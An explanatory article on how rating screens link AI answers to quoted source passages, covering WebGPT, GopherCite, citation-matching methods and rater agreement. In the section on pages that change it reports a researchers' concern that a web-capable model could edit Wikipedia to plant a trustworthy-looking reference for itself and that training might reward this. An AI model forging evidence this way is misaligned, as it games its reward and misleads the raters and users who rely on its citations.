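# Evaluator interfaces that link answer claims to highlighted source passages

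## What a rater has to check when an answer cites a source

An evaluator interface is the screen on which a person judges an AI system's answers. Many of these interfaces link each claim in the answer (a statement that a reader could check by itself) to a source span, the exact text in a web page or document that the system offers as evidence. Researchers call this link an attribution. The person judging is often a rater, whom a developer pays or asks to do so, though ordinary users of chatbots and search tools now see much the same displays.

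Four designs appear repeatedly in these interfaces. A clickable citation is a number or link after the claim that takes the reader to the source. An inline highlight colours the source passage within its surrounding text. A side-by-side view shows the claim and its evidence in separate boxes on the same screen, so that the reader can compare them. Quotations collected while browsing are extracts that the system saves as it searches the web and presents with its finished answer.

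### Why developers collect human judgments

Developers train their systems on raters' judgments because nobody can write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise. Lambert (2025) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. So raters typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

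These choices train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model so that this formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The developer can then generate many answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the score as the reward in further training.

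In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe an early OpenAI system that browsed the web and answered questions with references. They trained its final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. When the largest reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred its pick to a single unselected answer 68% of the time. A few dozen contractors therefore had a lot of influence over which answers were chosen, through their mistakes as well as their good judgment.

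The reward model can also lack context that the raters' screen leaves out. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations that a program has matched word for word to the source. Its reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs of answers. The researchers gave the model the quotation without the rest of the document so that it would have the same information as the raters. As a result, if the next paragraph of the source undercut the quotation, neither the raters nor the model could take that into account.

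AI systems now do much of this judging, and far more cheaply than people. But according to Lambert, leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and benchmarks still need people to establish the correct labels. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people can still help when the AI is unsure. Its AI rater, which looked facts up with a search engine, judged 87.7% of sentences correctly and easily beat the average person. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

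### Why raters judge support instead of researching the facts

People are rather bad at judging an answer's accuracy by researching it themselves. In the same Google DeepMind study, 475 participants used online research to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model, at about 25 an hour. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues had screened the participants for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, so inexperience might explain the result.

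Results from specialists suggest that explanation is incomplete. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports on questions from their own fields, and mixed in hidden claims with known answers. A difficult claim could take hours to check. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists got every sound claim wrong, they also misjudged nearly a quarter of the errors.

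Experts also disagree with each other about whether claims are factual. In *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, expert evaluators had an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Checking claims is also expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, spent about $7.50 per claim on a Japanese benchmark with three annotators per claim, even though a program had already gathered candidate pages for them.

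Nakano and colleagues faced this problem in 2021. Their raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot, and the team considered independent research too "difficult and subjective" to require. They instead asked raters whether the references supported each claim, for two reasons. First, the feedback is more accurate, because a claim may be technical, subjective or vague, and a rater can judge how well sources support it much more easily than whether it is correct. Second, the feedback is less noisy, because a developer can write an unambiguous procedure for judging support. Raters then agree more often, so the reward model learns more from each rating.

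They argued for these benefits without running a trial that compared raters with and without references. Later work lends the argument some support. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims, each with the passage behind the original verdict, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The sample was small, and someone else had already done the laborious work of finding the passages. The 94% is also not comparable with the 0.39 from *NewsBench*, which corrects for chance agreement. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study improved too, to 90.9%, after four rounds of ruling on disputes between the existing verdict and an AI agent's reasoned challenge to it. The agents became more capable over the rounds, so the better format cannot explain all of the improvement.

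### The seven checks

Asking about support makes the rater's job smaller, but the word covers several different steps. A rater who wants to accept a claim on the strength of its citation has to establish the following, in this order:

1. The source exists and opens.
2. The rater can find the passage in it.
3. The quoted words are in the source.
4. Those words support the whole claim.
5. The surrounding text does not change their meaning.
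6. The source is reliable.
7. No contrary or missing evidence matters.

A program can do most of the work on the first three checks. Opening a link needs no judgment, although some links lead nowhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3–13%. Finding the passage takes a person much more effort if the system supplies only an address, as Google's LaMDA did in 2022. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had 10,011 candidate pages and took their evidence from 667. Simple text matching can check the wording of a quotation, and this check is necessary because models can misquote. After its first round of fine-tuning, the model behind GopherCite quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time when it wasn't forced to.

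A citation can pass these checks even when the source's words don't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. Among the models from the leading developers, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 search more, by raising its limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, its rate of factual support fell from 79% to 17%, while its rates of working links and on-topic pages held steady.

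Those figures may somewhat understate how often the citations support the claims. An AI judge produced them, after the researchers calibrated it against their own review of 50 to 100 verdicts. Their software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures could come from sentences the citation was not meant to cover. The gap is still too large for the scoring method to explain, and it fits the observation in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) that research agents' typical failure is shifting from wrong answers to wrong citations.

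The word "whole" in check 4 matters because a single word can make a claim wrong. Fact-checkers reviewing disputed verdicts for *NewsBench* found a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired. The experts had accepted it, although some restrictions remained.

From check 5 onwards, the rater needs information from outside the quotation. A sentence can lose a qualifier when quoted without the rest of its paragraph, so the rubric in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, requires the meaning in context to match the intent of the claim. The same rubric classes personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums as unreliable. An example from WebGPT shows why check 6 matters. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and it quoted an unreliable source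 in support.

A developer can fix the permitted sources in advance so that raters don't have to judge whether a source is reliable. Niwa and colleagues did this with a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. Menick and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because no list would cover every claim of interest and even Wikipedia contains errors.

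Check 7 has no natural stopping point. Huang and colleagues point out that a claim can match its source perfectly while the source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked (selected because it favours the claim). Outdated sources are a common problem, as 46% of the questions in the Japanese benchmark have answers that can change over time. A rater cannot tell from the source span alone whether a newer page contradicts it.

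### The Castleford answer

An example from GopherCite illustrates these checks. The question asks for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. An earlier DeepMind model had answered "It's Bradford" without sources, which leaves a rater to find the evidence. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a page with that title: "Castleford is home to the rugby league Super League team Castleford Tigers." Raters marked this answer plausible, GopherCite's term for a reasonable, on-topic reply, but unsupported.

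Raters did not have to do the first three checks because the page came from a search engine, the screen displayed the passage, and the system could quote only words that appeared on the page.

The answer fails check 4. The claim is one word long, but giving it as the answer to this question means asserting that Castleford is in West Yorkshire, lies on the Aire and has a rugby league team. The quotation establishes only that it has the team. Menick and colleagues do not record the raters' reasons, but the reason was probably that the quotation does not mention the river. It does not mention the county either.

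The rest of the article might have supported the answer, because an article about a town usually names its river. The raters could not check, because they saw only the page title and the quotation and were told not to do outside research. They did not judge the source's reliability either, since the instructions told them to treat Wikipedia as always correct. No quotation about Castleford could reveal the question's complication on check 7, which is that Keighley is also a West Yorkshire town on the Aire with its own rugby league club.

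### Supported and true

Castleford does stand on the Aire, so the raters rejected a correct answer, as their instructions required. A claim is supported if the evidence shown is enough to establish it, whether or not the source is right, and true if it is correct about the world, whatever any source says. In practice, support from the evidence shown was not the only test. GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, and WebGPT's could accept common knowledge in place of a reference.

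Developers worry more about the opposite case, a false claim that its source supports. Menick and colleagues looked for such claims by testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters who saw each answer with its quotation judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. In a separate exercise, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect replies, and judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and cited a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

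The raters' comments suggest that they noticed the problem and approved the answers anyway. Better instructions might have prevented some of these approvals. Menick and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in requiring answers to quote a source. A system that must do so can hardly give the right answer about whether Red Bull makes people grow wings, because few sources say that it doesn't.

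## How the quoted passage is captured and matched to its source

A system can save a source passage while reading, write a quotation together with the answer, or have a program search for a matching passage once the answer is finished. This choice affects which checks software has run before the rater sees the answer and which errors remain. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the methods that use external evidence look for it before writing the answer, and 18% look for it afterwards.

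### Quoting while browsing

WebGPT used the web through a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the current part of the page, and replied with one command, such as searching, following a link or scrolling. To save a passage, it used the Quote command followed by the passage's text. If the browser found that text on the current page, it stored it with the page's title and domain name.

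The match was slightly looser than word for word. The program ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, and treated links as ordinary text. The model could also quote a whole passage by giving only its opening and closing words. Nakano and colleagues added this shorthand to save tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It also prevents the model from miscopying the middle of a long passage, because the model doesn't copy that part.

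The program searched a simplified version of the page. Other software had stripped the layout, converted PDFs to plain text and replaced each image with its text description, if it had one. So WebGPT could not quote a number that appeared only in a chart unless the image's description included it.

The model browsed until it chose to stop or reached a limit on its actions or on the total length of its quotations. It then received the question and the numbered extracts, without the pages they came from, and wrote its answer. A rater who read the extracts therefore had the same evidence as the model. Each number refers to an extract, and several extracts can come from one page. In an answer about why some words count as "bad", references 1, 2 and 3 all come from the same Vermont Public Radio page, so a rater who counted references would overestimate how many sources agreed.

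Matching an extract to its source could not show that the extract supported the answer sentence citing it. According to Nakano and colleagues, when WebGPT made things up, the cause was typically an error in paraphrasing or combining its material.

### Quoting while answering

GopherCite generated its answer and evidence as a single string containing a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document, each in its own brackets. In an answer about Scooby-Doo, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title was "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation was a sentence listing the cartoon's characters. The brackets allowed the rating screen to separate the claim from the evidence.

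A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole string splits into two parts:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

Here c stands for the documents the model has been given, usually from a search engine. The equation is the ordinary rule for the probability of two things together. It would also hold with the evidence first, but Menick and colleagues put the answer first. GopherCite generated an answer and then selected a passage to support it, whereas WebGPT collected passages and then wrote an answer from them. Putting the answer first let the researchers score answers separately from the evidence. It also let them give the model a ready-made claim and ask for evidence. However, the quotation may have little to do with why the model gave that answer, and the researchers did not try to ensure that the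 two were connected.

Constrained sampling kept the quotations accurate. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the likelier ones. GopherCite could pick any token while writing a claim. While it was writing a title, a program blocked every token that would depart from the titles of the supplied documents. While it was writing a quotation, the program blocked every token that would produce a run of words not found in those documents. In the Castleford answer, for example, the model could follow "Castleford is home to the" with "rugby", and could follow it with "famous" only if that phrase also occurred in the documents.

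The model reached the 75% rate of perfect quotation without this constraint after only 60 steps of fine-tuning, which Menick and colleagues kept short to preserve its general abilities. During later reinforcement learning, they also penalised wrong titles, inexact quotations and very short quotations, because their constraint software was an unfinished prototype. The penalty for short quotations makes sense even with perfect software, because a single common word can be found on almost any page but supports almost no claim.

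Newer models often copy accurately without any constraint. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer veterinary questions and back each claim with excerpts. The excerpts exactly matched the cited lines 93% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. An AI classifier, which was right in 89% of the cases the researchers checked by hand, judged most of the mismatches to be formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. But it judged more than 14% of Mistral's excerpts to be at least partly fabricated. Developers who rely on prompting therefore still need a program to check every quotation.

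Constraining the words also does not determine where a quotation should begin and end. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a requested passage and reproduce it exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model they tested, succeeded on only 56% of contract tasks. Smaller models substituted a similar token partway through, continued past the end of the passage, or stopped too soon. One stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure it was asked to reproduce in full.

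The researchers then restricted three smaller models to text that continued the source, much as GopherCite's constraint does. The average score barely changed, at 51.6% with the restriction and 51.9% without it. The restricted models scored zero on contracts, where the clauses had to go inside a data format that the restriction handled badly. A method that learned to adjust the models' choices at uncertain tokens raised the average to 70.3%. A model can also fail this test by choosing the wrong clause, so the scores understate how well models copy a passage they have correctly found.

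### Pointing to a sentence instead of copying it

A model can point to a passage and let software fetch the text, so the model doesn't have to copy it. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers building on Claude, works this way. Software splits each document into sentences. Claude then writes its answer with citations in a standard format, and the software converts each citation into a location and the text found there. SymGen, a research system, does something similar with structured data by having the model write a reference to a field instead of its value.

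Anthropic's example uses the document "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The response links the claim "the grass is green" to the first sentence and gives that sentence's position in the document, from character 0 up to, but not including, character 20.

Anthropic states in the May 2026 version of its documentation that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". It adds in its developer guide that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the developer did not provide. The guarantee therefore covers only the first three of the rater's seven checks, which are that the source exists, that the cited location exists in it, and that the displayed words are the document's own, at least as the software extracted them.

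The guarantee doesn't cover whether the quoted passage supports the claim. Anthropic reports that, in its evaluations, the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotations, but it gives no figures. Anthropic also doesn't promise a citation for every claim. Developers who use the feature to extract particular facts from a document have to check that each one came back with a value and a citation. They also have to judge whether the source is reliable. In the example above, the developer labels the document trustworthy and Claude receives that label, but nothing checks it.

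The file format affects how easily an interface can highlight a cited passage. For plain text, the software returns exact character positions, which the interface can highlight directly. For a PDF, the software returns the sentence and a page range, so the interface has to find the sentence on the page before highlighting it. Claude cannot use this feature to cite images or scanned PDFs that have no extractable text.

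### Finding the passage after the answer exists

The simplest way to find evidence for a finished answer is to search the source for similar wording. Menick and colleagues built such a method to compare with GopherCite. For an answer of n sentences, their program compared the answer with every run of n + 2 sentences in the source and kept the run with the highest ROUGE-L score. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The method takes little compute and always returns text copied from the source, but it can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words.

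A second model can handle paraphrase better. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for readers who want to check one detail without reading the evidence for a whole sentence. If a reader highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating" in an answer about food labels, a model first rewrites this as a statement that makes sense alone, with "consumers" in place of "they". The system then prompts a model for the source passages that support the rewritten statement. If a passage it returns isn't in the source, a program looks for a near match, and if that fails it repeats the prompt up to five times. If no attempt succeeds, the system falls back on the citation the answer already had or, if there was none, all the source documents.

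On long answers to questions, this cut the evidence from about 4,637 content words to 38. An automatic scorer found that the short passages supported 65% of the stand-alone facts and the full documents 71%. The gap was much wider in the researchers' own review of a small sample, where support was 59.5% for the short passages and 90.9% for the full documents. In the same review, the figures for summaries of several news articles were 39.0% and 91.5%. The passages often omitted the broader subject. For example, one mentioned the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but not that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

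Hirsch and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal representations of words in the answer and the source. The passages found this way supported only 18% of the stand-alone facts in long answers.

A matching program also needs to be able to report that it found no match. *SAFE* (2025) describes a system that attributes answers sentence by sentence. In a test, the system traced a ChatGPT summary of a paper back to that paper. Some sentences in the summary were invented, and the system attached seemingly random quotations to them. This is arguably worse for a rater than no citation, because an invented claim now has a real quotation beside it.

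The choice between citing while writing and citing afterwards depends on whether the developer cares more about correctness or coverage. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly with a small Llama model. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% and included 74%. Across all the datasets, human reviewers found every claim properly backed in 78% of the outputs cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Retrieval mattered at least as much as timing. On FEVER, supplying retrieved documents raised the correctness of citations made during writing from 27% to 77%.

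A system has to find the right document and then the right lines in it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably picked relevant documents but had much more trouble locating the precise span of text.

### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

An exact quotation is weak evidence that a passage supports an answer, as one set of GopherCite's baselines shows. Menick and colleagues paired reference answers from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, with different pieces of text from Wikipedia. Raters then judged whether each answer was both plausible and supported.

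| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Sentence most similar in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| Paragraph chosen by the dataset's human annotators | 83.5% |

The answers were the same throughout and all the evidence was verbatim, so the choice of passage accounts for the differences. Passage length probably contributed, because the annotators chose whole paragraphs while the other rows show single sentences.

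A better-known comparison from the same paper is harder to interpret. It used questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and tested Gopher, the model underlying GopherCite, before it was fine-tuned for the task, with a few examples in its prompt. Raters judged 20.7% of its answers plausible and supported when Gopher wrote its own evidence under the verbatim constraint, and 42.1% when it wrote only the answer and the word-overlap program chose the evidence.

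The two systems differed in more than when they chose evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing it afterwards doubles the quality of quotations. They used different prompts and therefore gave different answers, and an implausible answer failed however good its quotation was. The word-overlap system also made eight attempts at each question, each using a different search result. The researchers kept the attempt with the second-highest overlap score because that rule had earned the best human ratings in earlier tests. They describe no such selection for the constrained system. The word-overlap program also always showed at least three sentences of evidence, while the constrained model could end its quotation at any point.

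Only 20.7% of answers passed, even though the system restricted their quotations to source text. Training on human ratings raised the rate on the same questions to 46.3% for GopherCite's first answer after reinforcement learning, and to 66.9% when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers.

Current models still give verbatim quotations that don't fully support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and to give a verbatim quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 quoted verbatim at almost the same rate, and its quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims.

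Opus 5's quotations at least partly supported 97.7% of its claims, and the usual fault was a missing detail. Long claims only partly explained this shortfall. Searching the same guideline sections for fresh quotations raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%, so Opus 5 had quoted too little of the available evidence or the wrong part of it. The result suggests that developers can let the model quote as it writes, then run a second search for whatever the quotations leave out.

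### How much to quote

A longer quotation is more likely to cover the whole claim, but it takes longer to read. Hirsch and colleagues used news summaries that people had already matched to their sources to estimate how much text a reader would have to read to check one fact. The average was 128 characters if the system showed only the relevant spans, 279 if it showed the full sentences containing them, and 4,680 if it showed whole documents.

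The shortest matching span often leaves out context the rater needs. One method that Hirsch and colleagues tested selects source spans before writing, and for news summaries it showed readers about 33 content words per fact. An automatic scorer rated 80.3% of facts as supported by these spans when the facts were worded as in the summary, but only 58.0% after a model rewrote them to stand alone. A span that begins with "he" or "the company" can match the claim's wording without showing the rater who did what. Using whole sentences as the minimum, as Anthropic does by default, prevents mid-sentence cuts, but the name may still be in the previous sentence.

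Some systems shorten quotations by replacing the middle with an ellipsis, and GPT-5.4 does this often. In Kartáč and colleagues' tests, 80% of its excerpts matched the source exactly, and 93% matched once the program allowed for ellipses. *Verifiable by Construction* also counts a quotation as verbatim if it has an ellipsis in the middle, or if it differs from the source only in capitals, symbols or formatting.

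An ellipsis in a quotation can help or mislead the reader. One of the examples that Menick and colleagues wrote to teach Gopher its quotation format uses an article with two lists of Europe's extreme points, one that includes islands and one for the mainland only. The example quotation joins the heading "Mainland Europe" to the entry for Punta de Tarifa in Spain and omits the entry between them. This helps the reader because the heading shows which list the entry belongs to. If the same heading were joined to the southernmost point in the other list, which is on a Greek island, the quotation would be false even though every word came from the page. A program that checks each fragment separately would accept it. Requiring the fragments to appear in their original order would catch this error, because the Greek entry comes before the heading, but it would not catch an ellipsis that removes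 the word "not". The safest display therefore lets the rater restore the missing text.

### Pages that change

A match shows that the words were on the page when the program checked. WebGPT stored each extract as it browsed the live web, so the extract would survive if the page later changed, but a rater who visited the site might no longer find it there. A link that scrolls to the passage can fail for the same reason. Anthropic's character positions refer to the copy of the document that the developer sent. If the developer downloads the page again after a new opening sentence has been added, the positions will be wrong for the new copy, so the interface has to keep the original.

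Old copies of sources also cause problems. The reference answers in Natural Questions came from Wikipedia as it stood in 2018, while GopherCite searched the web at a later date. If a fact had changed in between, genuine quotations could support two different answers.

Nakano and colleagues noted that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself, and that training could reward this. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links. If a more capable system did plant a sentence this way, the quotation would match the page exactly, and a stored copy of the page would contain the same forged text.

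## Rating screens that put the quotation beside the answer

After software matches a quotation to its source, a rater still has to judge what the quotation establishes. Raters for WebGPT and GopherCite used very different screens for this. WebGPT raters reviewed two paragraph-length answers, each with its own set of references, and could mark each claim separately. GopherCite raters compared two shorter answers, each with a single quotation, and had two boxes to tick for each answer.

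### WebGPT's comparison procedure

Nakano and colleagues wanted comparisons to be as unambiguous as possible, so they gave raters a fixed procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
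5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of information at different levels of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and choose the more useful answer overall.

Raters made the comparisons in steps 6 and 7 on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. They used their own judgment for the final choice, but the researchers suggested a rough order of priority. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer addressed the core question, then additional helpful information. Coherence and citation errors were tied for fourth, and irrelevant information came last unless there was an extreme amount of it.

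Under this order, a rater could prefer a less informative answer with full support to a more informative one with an unsupported claim. Citing the wrong extract was a fairly minor fault as long as another extract supported the claim.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on each other because a claim counted as supported only if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. The raters therefore had to decide which references were reliable and what was common knowledge. In its summary of the project, OpenAI lists both as difficult judgment calls, along with how to weigh factual accuracy against qualities such as coherence.

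For most of the project, raters had to complete the whole procedure on only 10% of comparisons. On the rest, only the final choice was compulsory, so a rater could pick an answer without marking any claims. Towards the end, the researchers dropped the question flags, which they thought raters were overusing, and made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory for every comparison. They report one agreement rate for all raters and comparisons, so it is unclear whether marking claims led to better final choices.

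### Ten minutes and 73% agreement

A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the 21,548 that Nakano and colleagues collected took roughly 3,600 hours. They knew that labelling tasks are supposed to be quick and repeatable, but they saw no straightforward way to break this one into much simpler pieces.

The researchers hired 56 freelancers, most with at least an undergraduate degree, and paid them by the hour instead of by the task. Five of them produced about half of the project's data. New recruits went through a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater.

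Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. The researchers counted it as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. Under this scoring, two people choosing at random would score at least 50%. Corrected for chance, 73% comes to 0.46 at most, which isn't far above the 0.39 for the expert evaluators in *NewsBench*, though the two groups judged different things.

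These figures measure agreement about which answer was better, and two raters can agree on every claim's support and still prefer different answers. The figures look disappointing for a method meant to reduce noise, but Nakano and colleagues don't report how often raters gave the same claim the same mark, which would be a better test of their argument. The people who wrote the procedure agreed with the raters 74% of the time, hardly more often than the raters agreed with one another, which suggests that careless raters were not the main problem.

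Collecting more data is an inefficient way to overcome this noise. In the team's scaling experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. Doubling the 16,000 comparisons used for training would have taken about 2,700 more hours of rating.

Nakano and colleagues used a much simpler screen to compare WebGPT with the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum ELI5. They removed WebGPT's citations and references, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions. The researchers asked these raters to judge accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious. The raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Under the full procedure, with references, raters compared WebGPT's answers with those of people using the same browser and preferred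 WebGPT's 56% of the time.

Both the opponents and the screens differed, so we can't tell from the two percentages what the references contributed. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful, partly because minimal instructions make it hard to know why a rater preferred one answer.

### GopherCite's blue and grey boxes

Menick and colleagues modelled their screen on a chat window. The claim appeared in a blue box, and a grey box beside it held the source page's title and the quotation. In the example from the instructions, the question is about the angle of the Earth's tilt, the blue box contains "23.4°", and the grey box contains a sentence with the same figure from Wikipedia's article on axial tilt. Raters saw two such answers to each question.

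The researchers deliberately left out the page's web address so that raters would judge the quotation by itself, in keeping with the ban on outside research.

The instructions said the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model that might even be lying deliberately. The evidence, however, was "always a legitimate quotation from a Wikipedia article", and raters were to "assume that Wikipedia is always correct". Raters therefore had to judge only whether the quotation justified the answer.

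Geoffrey Irving, who helped supervise the project, said in a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*) that raters need information they can trust before they can check an answer against it.

For each answer, raters ticked one box if it was plausible and another if the quotation supported it. One of the paper's examples shows why the researchers needed both. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. Raters marked the answer supported because the quotation contained those words, but implausible because it didn't explain why the seeds are there.

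The other question asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", about a rugby match against New Zealand. GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted a verse with no date in it. Raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported. The answer was false, since the match took place in October 1972, and raters rejected it for lack of evidence without needing to know the right date.

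Raters then chose the answer they preferred. If only one answer earned both ticks, they had to choose it. Otherwise they could consider helpfulness, natural English and how little they had to read, for example because the evidence was shorter. Favouring less reading saves the rater time, but it also rewards the system for cutting its quotations to the minimum. Raters would withhold a tick if a quotation was too short to support the answer, but they couldn't see when it left out an inconvenient qualification.

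Raters also had to justify each choice in at least seven words and say which parts of the answers had mattered. They could declare a tie, but the researchers encouraged them to find a reason to choose.

### Choosing the raters

Nakano and colleagues trained a small group of freelancers, while Menick and colleagues screened a larger number of people from a crowdsourcing platform who were in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. Only 24 passed, by matching the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility, on support and on overall preference, excluding ties. After three more rounds, the researchers had a pool of 113 "super raters", who provided all the human ratings in the training data.

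Twenty comparisons are enough to exclude people who guess. If there were no ties, someone choosing at random would match 17 or more of the 20 preferences about once in 780 attempts. The test is much worse at separating good raters from fairly good ones. Someone who agrees with the researchers 75% of the time would still pass the preference test more than a fifth of the time.

The 85% is also not comparable with WebGPT's 74%, because it was an entry requirement that excluded ties, while the 74% was a measured rate that counted some ties as half an agreement.

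Selecting raters who agree with the researchers makes the ratings more consistent, but the raters may then share the researchers' blind spots. For example, Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their training data didn't cover quotations from satire, fiction or metaphor. Their quality checks therefore could not show how raters would handle such quotations.

The high failure rate may also mean that the task was hard to explain. Irving told AXRP that writing complete rating instructions is a research problem, and that nobody should expect raters to absorb them at first glance. He suggested that a model could eventually quote the relevant instruction to the rater, much as GopherCite quotes a source.

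Raters in each new experiment also took an attention check of four easy examples. After each example, the screen showed the correct ratings and the reasons for them, so the check also served as training. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right, and about 85% of people passed.

For evaluation, several people rated each answer independently, and the majority decided. Three super raters judged each Natural Questions answer. For ELI5 and TruthfulQA, the researchers recruited new raters and assigned six to each answer, because they expected to exclude some for failing attention checks. If the vote was tied, the answer was counted as not plausible and supported, so ties could only lower the reported scores.

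### Whether the raters read the quotations

A rater who sees a correct answer beside an official-looking quotation may approve the answer without reading the quotation. The GopherCite baselines described earlier can test this because they paired the same reference answers with different pieces of Wikipedia text. If raters had judged only the answers, all four versions would have scored about equally well.

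The approval rate fell from 83.5% to 3.5% when a random sentence replaced the annotators' passage, so the raters were plainly reading the quotations. Some articles were so short that a random sentence could happen to contain the answer, so the few approvals of random sentences don't necessarily mean the raters were careless. Menick and colleagues take the 19.1% approval rate for first sentences as a sign that many questions were easy, since an encyclopedia article often opens with its main facts.

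The test is still easy, because most random sentences have nothing to do with the question and a rater can dismiss them at a glance. A better test would use sentences that almost support the answer. Some of the closest-match sentences, which scored 51.3%, must have been like this, but nobody independently checked how many of them were sufficient, so raters may have approved some by mistake. The reference answers were also supposed to be correct, so the baselines can't show whether raters would catch a wrong answer beside a persuasive quotation.

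The raters also rejected about 19 of the 115 answers that came with the annotators' own passages. The raters may have been too strict, or the passages may have needed context that the screen didn't show. In either case, their 83.5% acceptance rate for these answers is a more realistic benchmark for GopherCite on this screen than 100%.

### GopherCite's scores

GopherCite came close to that benchmark. Raters judged 80% of its answers on Natural Questions plausible and supported, with a margin of error of about 6 points at 90% confidence. In direct comparisons with the reference answers and the annotators' passages, raters preferred GopherCite's answers and passages 49.5% of the time, counting ties as half. On ELI5, where answers are longer explanations, raters judged 67% plausible and supported.

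The 80% score came from a version of the system fine-tuned on highly rated examples, with the reward model picking the best of 64 answers. The 67% score came from a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning, with the best of 16. The researchers chose these settings because they had scored best with human raters, so both results may be slightly inflated.

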